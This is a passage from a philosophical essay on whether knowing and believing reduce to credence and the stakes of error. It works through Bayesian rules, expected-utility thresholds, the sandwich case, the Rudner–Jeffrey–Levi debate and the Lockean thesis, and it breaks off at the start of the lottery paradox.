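# Belief, Knowledge and Probability: Whether "I Know" Reduces to Confidence and Stakes

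## Belief, knowledge and degrees of confidence

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. Its oldest questions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a person knows that the bank is open. Philosophers who draw on probability theory work with degrees instead, and ask how confident the person is that the bank is open and how confident they ought to be. Philosophers disagree about how the two descriptions fit together, and about whether talk of knowing and believing reduces to confidence and how much a mistake would matter.

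Most people would say they know what they had for breakfast, but few would accept a bet on it that paid one dollar if they were right and cost a billion dollars if they were wrong. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) admits to both attitudes about his own breakfast. Refusing the bet seems sensible, but it also seems to admit doubt, which makes it unclear what the person meant by "I know".

Weatherson presents the difficulty as a puzzle about what reasoning can start from. If knowledge requires absolute certainty, people know at most trivialities, such as that a thing is identical with itself, which are no help in planning a dinner for friends. If it requires only some fixed level of certainty below the maximum, a host could have just enough evidence to know that a friend has no peanut allergy and still be wrong to take this for granted when cooking, because a mistake could kill the friend.

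One possible solution is to treat "I know" as a statement about risk, meaning that the speaker is confident enough to act, given the consequences of being wrong. Assessing this idea requires a few tools from probability and decision theory.

### Credence and the rules of probability

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer who is 95 per cent confident that the bank is open today has a credence of 0.95 in that claim. Bayesian philosophers hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability.

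- Negation: P(not A) = 1 − P(A). The customer's credence that the bank is shut should be 0.05.
- Conjunction of independent claims: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), where two claims are independent if the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the other. If the customer also has a credence of 0.9 that a parcel has arrived at home, the credence that both claims are true should be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The product shrinks quickly. Ten independent claims at 0.95 each have only about a 0.60 probability of all being true.
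- Conditional probability: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. Say the customer gives 0.04 to today's being a local holiday, and 0.01 to its being a holiday with the bank open anyway. The probability that the bank is open, given a holiday, is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25.

Conditional probabilities also determine how a person should respond to new evidence. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, the person assigns zero probability to every possibility the evidence excludes and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. A customer should therefore move from 0.95 to 0.25 on learning that today is a holiday, or to 0.94 / 0.96, about 0.98, on learning that it is not.

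A well-known argument for obeying these rules appeals to bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example in which someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. If they are willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, they spend $105 and collect $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument concerns how credences ought to be, and Jackson writes in *The Cognitive Science of Credence* that real ones can be "fuzzy, messy, irrational, and incoherent".

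An older tradition defined credence by betting. On this view, a person who will pay up to $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Few philosophers now accept this as a definition. Eriksson and Hájek, whose example Jackson repeats, imagine a Zen monk who is confident that Mount Everest stands across the valley but is indifferent among all outcomes and so has no inclination to bet on it. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, mentions people who refuse to bet because they have a high credence that gamblers go to hell. Bets are evidence of credence, but a person may refuse to bet because of what they want or fear, not because they doubt the proposition.

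### Expected utility

Decision theorists combine credences with preferences. They represent how much a person values an outcome with a number, called its utility. To calculate the expected utility of an act, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of how people should choose means to their ends is that they should maximize expected utility, though the theory faces serious challenges, including risk aversion.

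A short calculation partly explains the breakfast bet. In *Rationality*, a chapter of the same book, Weatherson describes Coraline, who would refuse to bet on the date of the Battle of Agincourt at a billion to one but accept at ten to one. Suppose her credence in the date is 0.999999, and treat dollars as utility. At a billion to one, she has a 0.999999 chance of winning $1 and a 0.000001 chance of losing $1,000,000,000, so the bet is worth about $1 − $1,000, a loss of $999. At ten to one, the possible loss of $10 reduces the bet's value by only a thousandth of a cent, so the bet is worth almost $1. Coraline can therefore refuse the first bet and accept the second without any change in her confidence about the date.

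People may also refuse such offers because being offered those terms by a stranger gives them reason to suspect a trick. In that case, the refusal is poor evidence of what they knew before the offer.

### Outright belief and knowledge

Outright belief is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking a claim to be true. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it (believe it is false) or suspend judgment. Jackson, for example, believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, disbelieves that Notre Dame beat Ohio State at football the previous year, and suspends judgment on whether a fair coin will land heads.

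Everyday English does not clearly separate belief from confidence. A spectator who considers the home team the favourite may say "I believe they'll win" while seeing a real possibility that they will lose. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) counts this as belief only in a weak sense; outright belief is closer to being sure, or to having settled the question. Outright belief also affects behaviour. In *Full & Partial Belief*, Genin gives the example of a New Yorker who believes that the A train is running express, and who uses that claim as a premise in planning to take the A train to Harlem but a local to the Museum of Natural History.

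Knowledge asks for more than belief, and philosophers have never agreed on a full definition. Nearly all of them grant three things about it.

Knowledge requires truth. Sports fans whose team came back to win in the final seconds may say they "knew" it would lose, because they had felt sure of it. Allan Hazlett takes such talk literally and denies that "know" requires truth, but most epistemologists consider it exaggeration.

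Knowledge also requires belief, though this requirement faces stronger objections. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and gets many other dates right, while thinking that he is only guessing. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, and later experiments suggest that many ordinary speakers agree. Defenders of the belief requirement reply either that Albert tacitly believes his answer or that he is too unsure to know it.

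A belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. If William is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he still did not know that it would. Even a belief held for good reasons can be true by luck. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined thirsty travellers who mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was reasonable and true, but they seem not to have known it.

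William is a difficult case for attempts to define knowledge in terms of confidence. However high his credence, and even if the coin lands as he expected, he has still only guessed the result.

### The risk-management view

In its strongest plain form, the view is that people must act on claims they cannot be certain of and have no time to weigh every possible error before each act, so they treat some claims as settled. Whether a sensible person treats a claim as settled depends on how likely it is to be true and on the stakes, meaning how much they stand to lose by relying on it if it is false, compared with what they gain if it is true. On this view, to believe a claim is to be confident enough, at those stakes, to rely on it, and people say "I know" to express the decision to do so.

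The view handles the opening cases well. The breakfast claim is safe to rely on for any ordinary purpose, which doesn't include risking a billion dollars. The host's evidence about the allergy is good enough for small talk but too weak for cooking. The view also uses only credences and preferences, which decision theorists need anyway. Mark Kaplan used this point to challenge those who think belief is something more. If beliefs support the same acts as credences, they are superfluous, and if they support different acts, the person should follow the credences. The challenge may be persuasive partly because credence-based decision theory came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* points out that if a theory based on outright beliefs had come first, defenders of credences would be the ones who had to justify their view.

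Three claims are bundled together here:

- The reduction claim: belief is nothing over and above credence, taken together with the person's practical situation.
- The stakes claim: the credence that a person needs in order to rely on something, and so to believe it, rises with the stakes.
- The expression claim: a speaker who says "I know" expresses the decision to rely.

A philosopher can accept either the reduction or the stakes claim without the other. One who sets a single fixed threshold for belief, for example, accepts a reduction and rejects the stakes claim. Williamson accepts part of the stakes claim, since he thinks willingness to rely on a proposition may fall as the stakes rise, but he denies that this willingness corresponds to credence. Weatherson holds that knowledge itself varies with a person's interests, but ties the variation to long odds. He argues that high stakes nearly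 always bring long odds, but that long odds can also arise where little is at stake, for instance where checking first would be trivially easy.

The expression claim is about speech, and someone could accept it while holding that belief and credence are separate attitudes. It also leaves out the requirement that what is known must be true. If the bank turns out to be shut, the customer may have been sensible to rely on its being open, but did not know that it was open.

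### What "reduces to" means

In this debate, reduction is the thesis that facts about belief or knowledge are nothing over and above facts about credences, possibly together with preferences and the truth of the claim. "Nothing over and above" is vague, and Jackson distinguishes three ways to make it precise in *The relationship between belief and credence*.

On the simplest reading, to reduce belief to credence is to say that believing the bank is open is the same thing as having a high enough credence that it is. But identity is symmetric, so this alone does not make credence more basic than belief.

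On another reading, belief reduces to credence if it supervenes on credence, meaning that there can be no difference in belief without a difference in credence. This gives a useful test for the risk-management view. Two customers might each have a credence of 0.95 that the bank is open, but one will lose a house if a payment does not go in today, while the other wants change for a parking meter. If the stakes claim is right, the second may believe that the bank is open while the first does not. Belief that the bank is open would then not supervene on credence that it is open, and a reductionist would have to include the customers' preferences in what belief supervenes on. Genin notes that some theorists hold this view, on which credences do not determine a person's beliefs without information about the person's preferences.

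The most demanding reading is grounding, which means that a person has the belief because they have the credence. Grounding is generally taken to entail supervenience, but not the reverse, since two things can vary together without either explaining the other. The risk-management view needs grounding, or something equally strong, because its defenders want confidence and stakes to explain why a person believes.

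Another distinction is between what belief is and when it is rational. The threshold view is the descriptive claim that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some level. The Lockean thesis is its normative counterpart, that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a high enough credence in it. In Williamson's example, a juror raises her probability that the accused is guilty as strong evidence comes in, but holds off from believing it until she has heard the closing arguments. If her credence has passed the threshold, a defender of the threshold view must say that she already believes he is guilty, even if she thinks she is withholding belief. A defender of the Lockean thesis can accept that she does not yet believe it, but must criticize her for this if her credence is rational. Williamson thinks she may have good practical reasons for waiting.

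### The rival positions

- Credence-first philosophers take credence to be the basic attitude and reduce belief to it, either as credence 1 or as credence above a threshold.
- Belief-first philosophers reverse the order, so that a credence of 0.9 in rain is, on a common version, a belief that the probability of rain is 0.9.
- Knowledge-first philosophers explain belief by way of knowledge; for Williamson, to believe something is to be disposed to treat it as if one knew it.
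- Dualists hold that people have both outright beliefs and credences, and that neither reduces to the other.
- Eliminativists deny that one of the attitudes exists at all: Richard Jeffrey suspected that ordinary belief was a leftover which a theory of degrees would replace, while Terence Horgan compares Bayesian epistemology to alchemy.

The risk-management view belongs to the credence-first family, in the version where the threshold moves with the stakes, also known as pragmatic credal reductivism.

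Each position faces a difficulty. If belief is credence 1, decision theory seems to require people to accept bets at extraordinary odds on everything they believe, even on what they had for breakfast. Defenders respond that credence is less closely tied to betting than this assumes. Belief-first philosophers must account for small children and animals, which seem to be more or less confident of things without having any concept of probability. Those who eliminate belief must explain why so much ordinary talk about people's minds is mistaken. Dualists posit more kinds of mental state than the others, so they must answer Kaplan's challenge by identifying something that outright belief does and a high credence cannot.

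## How the cost of being wrong sets a threshold for relying on a claim

The risk-management view ties belief to being confident enough to rely on a claim, and decision theory supplies a figure for "confident enough".

Suppose a person can either rely on a claim or take a safe option. Relying leaves them better off than the safe option by an amount G if the claim is true, and worse off by an amount L if it is false. With the safe option as the zero point, the choice looks like this:

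| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the claim | +G | −L |
| Take the safe option | 0 | 0 |

If c is the person's credence in the claim, the expected utility of relying on it is c × G − (1 − c) × L. The expected utility of the safe option is 0, so relying is the better choice when

c × G > (1 − c) × L.

Adding c × L to both sides gives c × (L + G) > L. Dividing by L + G then gives the threshold:

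c > L / (L + G).

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines someone wondering whether the ice on Lake Carnegie is thick enough for skating. They think it four times as likely to be thick enough as not, which is a credence of 0.8. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a dunking is bad, the threshold for skating is 1/2 and they should skate. If the dunking is more than four times as bad as the skating is good, the threshold rises above 0.8 and they should stay on the shore. Someone betting on the ice could match the size of the stake to their confidence, but a skater, Jeffrey writes, "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Many acts, unlike confidence, don't come in degrees, so there has to be a level of confidence at which a person should switch from one act to the other.

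G and L are differences between outcomes, so the safe option need not be equally good in all circumstances. Weatherson describes Ragnar, who can walk to work or take the bus. Walking is worth 5 to him if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while the bus is worth 4 if it stays dry and 3 if it rains. If he walks, he relies on it staying dry. Compared with taking the bus, he gains 1 if he is right and loses 3 if he is wrong, so his threshold is 3/4. The probability of rain is 0.4, so his credence that it will stay dry should be 0.6. That is below the threshold, so he should take the bus even if he thinks it will probably stay dry.

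The formula assumes that relying on the claim does not affect whether it is true, and that people should maximize expected utility. A risk-averse person might reasonably want more confidence than the formula requires.

### The sandwich case

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, give a pair of cases, Low and High, in which only the stakes differ. Hannah has put three sandwiches in the fridge and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In Low, Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter, and Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right. In High, the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, whose peanut allergy is so severe that the peanut butter sandwich would kill him. He only slightly prefers almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognize the tuna by sight but cannot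 tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna.

Ross and Schroeder do not put numbers on the outcomes, so the payoffs here are invented. The safe option for both guests is tuna. Suppose that Almira would enjoy almond butter 1 unit more than tuna, and peanut butter 4 units less. The threshold for relying on Hannah's word is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. For Algernon the gain is also 1, but the loss is 1,000,000, so the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,000,001, or about 0.999999.

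Now suppose Sarah's credence in what Hannah told her is 0.99. Giving Almira the sandwich on the right has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95, which is better than the tuna. Giving it to Algernon has an expected utility of about 0.99 − 10,000, which is far worse. Sarah's evidence and confidence are the same in both cases, but she should rely on the claim only in Low.

A million is an arbitrary figure for a death, but Sarah needs a finite one. If she treated Algernon's death as infinitely bad, no credence below 1 would be high enough. Then she could not serve him the tuna either, since Hannah might have used the same knife for all three sandwiches.

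Ross and Schroeder use the cases to discuss whether high stakes can deprive Sarah of knowledge. The calculation covers only what she should do.

### Long odds without high stakes

The threshold depends on the ratio of L to G, so multiplying both by a thousand leaves it unchanged. This is why Jeffrey notes that the information in a table of utilities lies in the ratios between the entries.

The threshold can be modest even when the possible loss is large. An investment firm might be so rich that winning a million dollars would be as good for it as losing a million would be bad. If it could win or lose that sum on whether a bank is open today, its threshold would be only 0.5.

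The threshold can also be very high when hardly anything is at stake. A customer about to walk ten minutes to the bank could look up its opening hours in two seconds. Setting off without looking saves two seconds if the bank is open. If it is shut, the customer wastes 600 seconds instead of two, a loss of 598. If only time matters, the threshold is 598/600, or about 0.997. A customer with a credence of 0.95 should therefore look up the hours, although the firm should take the million-dollar gamble at the same credence.

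High stakes tend to raise the confidence needed to rely on a claim, partly because large losses usually hurt more than equally large gains help. In Jeffrey's example, a man of moderate means who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break should accept an even bet of $1 that it will hold, but not an even bet of $1,000.

Thresholds can also be very low. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends the search for knowledge against the suggestion that nobody can find what they do not already know. Jeffrey reads part of this defence as a calculation of expected utility. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort that a failed search would waste, the threshold is 1/1,001, and it is rational to search even if the probability of success is only 0.001. Jeffrey takes this attitude, sometimes called faith, to be commitment to a course of action rather than intellectual acceptance that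 knowledge is attainable. The case is awkward for the risk-management view because the searcher is confident enough to act on the claim but surely does not believe it. A defender would have to add that belief also requires a credence above some minimum, such as one half, however favourable the stakes.

### Accepting a scientific hypothesis

In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated whether the consequences of error also determine when a scientist may accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists' values, already known to influence which problems they study, also enter into the testing of hypotheses. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that its probability is high enough. The probability required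 depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".

In Rudner's example, people would demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also asked how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. His claim was about what accepting a hypothesis involves, and he left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out whether working scientists consciously make such judgments.

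Rudner drew support from statistics, where researchers choose a test's significance level, which is the probability that the test will reject the hypothesis if it is true. The usual levels, such as 0.05 and 0.01, are conventions. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, thought that researchers should set the level according to the consequences of error. Neyman (1957) explains in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* that a level of 0.001 may be appropriate where rejecting a true hypothesis would have grave results. But a stricter level also makes the test miss more false hypotheses. Relaxing the level from 0.01 to 0.02 or 0.05 can sometimes raise the chance of detecting an important falsehood from under 0.5 to about 0.8.

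Neyman's significance level and the threshold L / (L + G) both depend on how serious an error would be, but the level limits how often a test rejects true hypotheses, while the threshold sets how confident a person must be on a particular occasion. At a level of 0.01, the test would reject a true hypothesis one time in a hundred. The probability that a rejected hypothesis is true can be higher or lower than 1 per cent, because it also depends on how probable the hypothesis was before the test.

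Neyman also thought that accepting a hypothesis is a decision to behave in a certain way, perhaps until new experiments are done. A researcher cannot deduce that a hypothesis is false from results that would be improbable if it were true, because improbable things sometimes happen, so Neyman called this last step of research an "act of will". The decision may be to start a vaccination programme or to change the direction of research. Neyman and his colleagues more or less abandoned a model of the distribution of galaxies that assumed a stationary universe, because it did not fit the observations well, but then decided to give it another chance with different assumptions about observational error. He counts both decisions as acts of will.

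This sounds like the risk-management view, since it makes acceptance a decision that takes the cost of error into account, but Neyman did not identify that decision with belief. When he flew for pleasure, he was "firmly convinced" that the plane would not crash, yet he bought accident insurance anyway. If believing a claim just meant relying on it, he would not have believed that the flight was safe when he bought the policy. A defender of the risk-management view could reply that Neyman relied on the plane's safety when he decided to board but not when he decided about insurance, so he believed the claim for one purpose and not for the other.

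### One hypothesis, many decisions

Jeffrey based his reply to Rudner on this dependence on purposes. Suppose a manufacturer tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole batch is free of active virus contains no information about what the vaccine is for. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and an error would be much worse if it were for children.

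Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.999, while the threshold is 0.99 for a vet treating monkeys and 0.99999 for a doctor treating children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis and the doctor acts on it, the doctor takes too great a risk. If the scientist rejects it, the monkeys go without a vaccine they should have had. Using the strictest threshold for every purpose does not help, because it is too strict for the less demanding ones. But if the scientist reports the probability, the vet and the doctor can each make the right decision. The problem is harder for a law of nature, which bears on so many decisions that the harm from an error has no single value.

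Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting hypotheses would require value judgments, but concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and that this acceptance also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his position. His answer is more convincing for credences than for published reports. A customer can be 95 per cent confident that the bank is open without having an opinion about how confident they are. A scientist who publishes the figure 0.999 has asserted something that could be wrong, and must have decided that the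 calculation was reliable enough to publish.

Jeffrey admitted two other difficulties with his proposal: it needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given a body of evidence, and it bears little resemblance to science as people ordinarily think of it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

His argument also creates a problem for the risk-management view. If Almira and Algernon came to lunch on the same day, Sarah should rely on Hannah's word when serving one of them but not the other. If belief is a decision to rely on a claim, the question of whether Sarah believes that the sandwich on the right is almond butter has no answer until someone specifies which guest she is serving. Ordinary questions about belief do not seem incomplete in this way.

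### Acceptance and the aims of inquiry

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both Rudner's conclusion and Jeffrey's alternative. He published his reply in 1960, and Audi (1982) sets it out in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Levi mainly argued that someone can accept a hypothesis without any practical objective, so accepting it is not the same as choosing to act on it. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a minimum probability, but denied that the investigator's own values or preferences must determine that minimum. He held that scientists committed to the shared rules of scientific inference need make no further value judgments when they apply them. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) argued that the methods of modern statistics do not commit anyone to reducing acceptance to action.

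If practical costs do not set the minimum, something else must, and Levi looked for it in the aims of inquiry. His first book, *Gambling with Truth* (1967), began what Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes as a decision-theoretic reconstruction of epistemology. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) identifies truth and information as the basic values in that theory. An inquirer who cared only about avoiding error could accept only certainties and would learn very little. One who also wants information has a reason to risk some error. The gain and the loss are both intellectual, and they are the same whether the vaccine is for children or for monkeys. Other philosophers have derived thresholds for belief from the value of having true beliefs.

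Audi defends a similar separation between acceptance and action, and applies it to Rudner's drug. A scientist might already have a rule against accepting any hypothesis with a probability below 0.99. If the evidence meets that standard, the scientist can accept that the drug is not toxic and still oppose its general use until there have been more tests. The same scientist might take the drug if the only alternative were death.

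Rudner could still ask why the standard should be 0.99 instead of 0.9. Audi concedes that choosing a standard involves evaluation, but says Rudner has not shown that the evaluation must be moral. This seems correct. Rudner's argument shows that a scientist who accepts uncertain hypotheses must have some view about how much error matters, but that view could concern the value of getting things right rather than harm to patients. Audi also thinks that accepting a hypothesis in science implies believing it. If he and Levi are right, a person can believe a claim without deciding to rely on it for any practical purpose, and the risk-management view is wrong about what belief is.

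Institutions often formally distinguish endorsing a claim from acting on it. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) describes two kinds of standing that a claim about risk can have in an organization such as a bank. "Assurance-grade knowledge" is good enough for board approval, audits or reports to a regulator. A "working commitment" can justify monitoring, stress tests or precautions while the evidence is incomplete. Assa argues that probability alone does not determine which standing a claim has.

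Much of this is compatible with Jeffrey's position, since precautions may have a lower threshold than certification. Assa's objection that probability thresholds fail in lotteries and similar cases comes from earlier philosophers. Assa's more distinctive argument is that a claim can be probable without being robust, in which case a high probability would not be enough for certification. For example, a bank might reach a true conclusion using a model that would have given false reassurance if the data or assumptions had been slightly different. A defender of probabilities could reply that doubts about the model should already have lowered the probability. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns what an institution is entitled to certify, and does not show that someone with suitable credences and utilities also needs beliefs to decide what to do.

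### The Bayesian challenge

The threshold formula uses only one credence and two utilities, so adding whether Sarah believes the claim would not change the result. Kaplan's challenge to outright belief, often called the Bayesian challenge, starts from this apparent redundancy.

Suppose Sarah has a credence of 0.99 in what Hannah told her and also believes it outright. If the belief leads her to treat the matter as settled, she will give Algernon the sandwich on the right, with a one in a hundred chance of killing him. If she instead chooses by expected utility, she will give him the tuna, and the belief will have made no difference to her choice.

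Reductionists can respond that the calculation already includes belief, for example as a credence above L / (L + G). Belief is then harmless, but it adds nothing to the credence and the utilities. Dualists often reply that belief simplifies reasoning for people who cannot calculate everything. Eliminativists drop belief altogether, and Jackson lists Jeffrey, Patrick Maher, Stephen Stich and Richard Pettigrew among those sympathetic to this.

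The challenge does not establish eliminativism by itself, because it concerns what a rational person needs to choose well, whereas eliminativism is a claim about which attitudes people have. People might have beliefs even if an ideal decision-maker would need none, just as they have habits that such a decision-maker would not need.

Eliminativists also need what Jackson calls an extensive error theory, because so much ordinary talk assumes that people have beliefs. A court may ask whether a defendant believed a gun was loaded, and parents may say that a child is looking in the cupboard because she believes the biscuits are there. If nobody has beliefs, explanations like the parents' are never literally true, and eliminativists must explain why they are so useful for predicting what people will do. Eliminativists could say that people described as believing something usually have a high credence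 in it. But if high credence makes the descriptions accurate, belief has been reduced to credence, not eliminated.

Weatherson adds that anyone who wants to use probabilities alone must also explain how the probabilities change. A customer who conditionalizes on today being a holiday treats that evidence as certain. Jeffrey devised a rule for cases in which experience makes a claim more or less probable without making it certain. Weatherson doubts that people learn this way, and reports never having learned the precise probability of one thing without learning something else for sure.

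If Weatherson is right, people need some all-or-nothing attitude towards their evidence. But the evidence might consist of only a few claims, such as that a sign on the bank's door appears to read "closed". People could treat those as certain without outright believing the many ordinary claims they regard as open to some doubt, such as claims about what is in a sandwich or whether a bank will be open tomorrow.

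## Belief as confidence above a fixed threshold

A reductionist about belief can leave out the stakes. On the simplest version, believing that the bank is open is just having a credence above a fixed threshold that it is open. The threshold is the same for a customer who might lose a house as for one who wants change for a parking meter. Richard Foley, who gave this view its modern form in the early 1990s, noticed that it implies a normative thesis, that believing something is rational exactly when having a credence above the threshold is rational. Foley named this the Lockean thesis after some remarks in Book IV of John Locke's *Essay*.

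The converse does not hold, because a dualist can accept the Lockean thesis as a norm that keeps two separate attitudes consistent and still deny that belief is a kind of credence.

The oldest complaint about both claims is that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If the threshold is 0.9, someone with a credence of 0.901 in rain has a belief that someone with a credence of 0.899 lacks, though both will prepare for rain in the same way. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) lists the threshold's value, and the reason for it, among the unanswered questions for Bayesians who talk of belief. One reply is that the threshold is vague. *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (Dorst) compares believing with being flat, busy or heavy. A road is flat if it is flat enough, and the lack of an exact cutoff angle is no objection to the word. But vagueness explains only why the threshold is not sharp, not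 why it should lie somewhere around 0.95 rather than around 0.6.

### A threshold from the value of truth

Easwaran and Dorst answer the complaint by deriving the threshold from the aims of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Suppose that a true belief is worth R, that a false belief costs W, and that having no belief on the matter is worth 0. For someone with credence c in a claim, the expected value of believing it is

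c × R − (1 − c) × W.

This is greater than 0 when c > W / (R + W). If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one is worth −2, the person should believe anything in which their credence is above 2/3.

The threshold for believing has the same formula as the threshold for acting, L / (L + G), but L and G are now losses and gains in accuracy. Sarah's threshold for believing what Hannah told her about the sandwiches is therefore the same whether she is feeding Almira or Algernon.

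The derivation depends on several assumptions that Dorst sets out. One is that a person should have whichever beliefs maximize expected accuracy, as calculated from their own credences. Another is that the accuracy of a set of beliefs is the sum of the accuracy of its members, as an exam mark is the sum of the marks for each question. Dorst argues that the derivation doesn't need this second assumption if the order in which someone considers claims doesn't affect what it is rational for them to believe.

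Dorst rejects the further assumption that all true beliefs are equally good and all false ones equally bad, whatever they are about. Most people would say they think a coin will land heads at least once in three tosses, which has a probability of 0.875. But if they were told that a study gives a 0.9 probability that a new fundamental particle exists, many would wait for more data before saying they think it does. No single threshold fits both responses. Dorst concludes that R and W vary with the claim and the inquiry, so the threshold varies too, and sometimes falls below one half. This variation comes from what people are trying to find out, not from what they stand to lose by acting.

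The most important assumption for the paradoxes below is that only accuracy restricts which beliefs a person may have. No separate rule requires the beliefs to be consistent, or the person to believe whatever follows from them. Levi also weighed the value of truth and information against the risk of error, but he required from the start that beliefs be closed under deduction. According to Dorst, that requirement is the only reason Levi's theory did not lead to the Lockean thesis.

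### Belief gambles

The formula gives a threshold above one half only if W is greater than R, and it isn't obvious why a false belief should be worse than a true one is good. Skipper's *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with Mr. Hazard, who sees no reason to think that the number of stars is odd or that it is even, but picks one and believes it anyway. Nearly everyone thinks he should suspend judgment. Yet if truth and error matter equally, the threshold is 0.5, and believing that the number is odd has the same expected value as suspending judgment. If truth matters more, Mr. Hazard should believe both that the number is odd and that it is even, since he is bound to gain R and lose W, and R is larger.

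William James thought that seeking truth and avoiding error were separate aims, and that temperament determined how a person balanced them. On that view, Mr. Hazard is merely bolder than other people. Skipper looks for a reason in the theory of accuracy to condemn him, but finds none that works. If people should always choose the attitude with the best worst outcome, Mr. Hazard is wrong to gamble, but then people should also never believe anything they are not certain of. False beliefs may do more practical harm than true beliefs do good, but a threshold based on harm no longer comes from accuracy alone.

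Dorst defends the asymmetry with the example of a fair coin. Someone who believes both that it will land heads and that it will land tails is sure to have one true belief and one false one. That person seems less accurate than someone who believes neither, so a false belief must reduce accuracy more than a true one increases it. Skipper, who also credits the point to Florian Steinberger, replies that this gets the explanation backwards. People are reacting to the irrationality of believing both, which the values were supposed to explain.

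Skipper's reply seems right, but it does limited damage. Easwaran also assumes that W is at least as large as R, but thinks this is a matter of terminology if attitudes differ in the norms that govern them. An attitude for which reaching the truth mattered more than avoiding error would be closer to guessing than to what philosophers mean by outright belief.

Most defenders of the threshold view have in mind a threshold well above one half. On the accuracy argument, a threshold of 0.9 requires a false belief to be nine times as bad as a true one is good, and a threshold of 0.99 requires it to be ninety-nine times as bad. The argument improves on the bare threshold view by explaining what the threshold depends on, but it doesn't establish what this ratio should be.

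### From a norm to a reduction

The argument so far concerns what it is rational to believe, but Dorst also argues that belief is nothing more than credence. He imagines a philosopher, Billy, who announces that he has discovered a new mental attitude called "thredence". People have a thredence in a claim exactly when their credence in it is at least 0.3 and below 0.4, and its main effect is to make certain bets reasonable. Billy has clearly only coined a new word for a range of credences. Dorst's principle is that philosophers should recognize a mental attitude only if they need it to explain and predict what people do. If a rational person's beliefs can be worked out from their credences and the epistemic priorities of the context, then philosophers have no more need to recognize belief as a separate attitude than thredence.

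Dorst uses exam grades to answer the possible objection that a belief is simply right or wrong, while a credence of 0.98 in a truth always falls a little short of perfect accuracy. A student who scores 98 has the best possible grade, an A, but not the best possible score, and nobody concludes that grades are something in addition to scores.

Easwaran accepts almost the same mathematics but draws the opposite conclusion. For Easwaran, beliefs are the real mental states, and a probability function is only a way to summarize a pattern of beliefs and show that it makes sense. Many probability functions will usually fit the same pattern, so there may be no fact about which one is the person's own. Someone about to toss a fair coin believes that the *chance* of heads is one half, but has no belief about whether it will land heads. On Easwaran's view, the person doesn't have a further attitude of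 being exactly 0.5 confident in heads.

The theorem linking belief to a threshold therefore cannot show which attitude is basic, because credence-first and belief-first philosophers can both use it. Dorst also claims that credences do all the explaining, which is easiest to defend for ideally rational people. Williamson's juror is highly confident of guilt but holds off from believing it until the closing speeches, and so seems to have a credence without the belief that should go with it. Dorst proposes to represent imperfect people by collections of ideal states, so that a person with conflicting views about which way a street runs has two separate states of mind, each internally consistent. It is less clear how this would help with the juror, who doesn't seem to be of two minds about anything.

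### The lottery and the preface

The Lockean thesis says that it is rational to believe anything in which a high credence is rational (sufficiency), and only such things (necessity). In two well-known paradoxes, these claims conflict with closure under conjunction, the principle that anyone who rationally believes each of two propositions may rationally believe both together. Applied repeatedly, the principle lets a person combine any number of beliefs into one.

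Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an objection to the claim that confidence above a fixed threshold is sufficient for belief. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.99.

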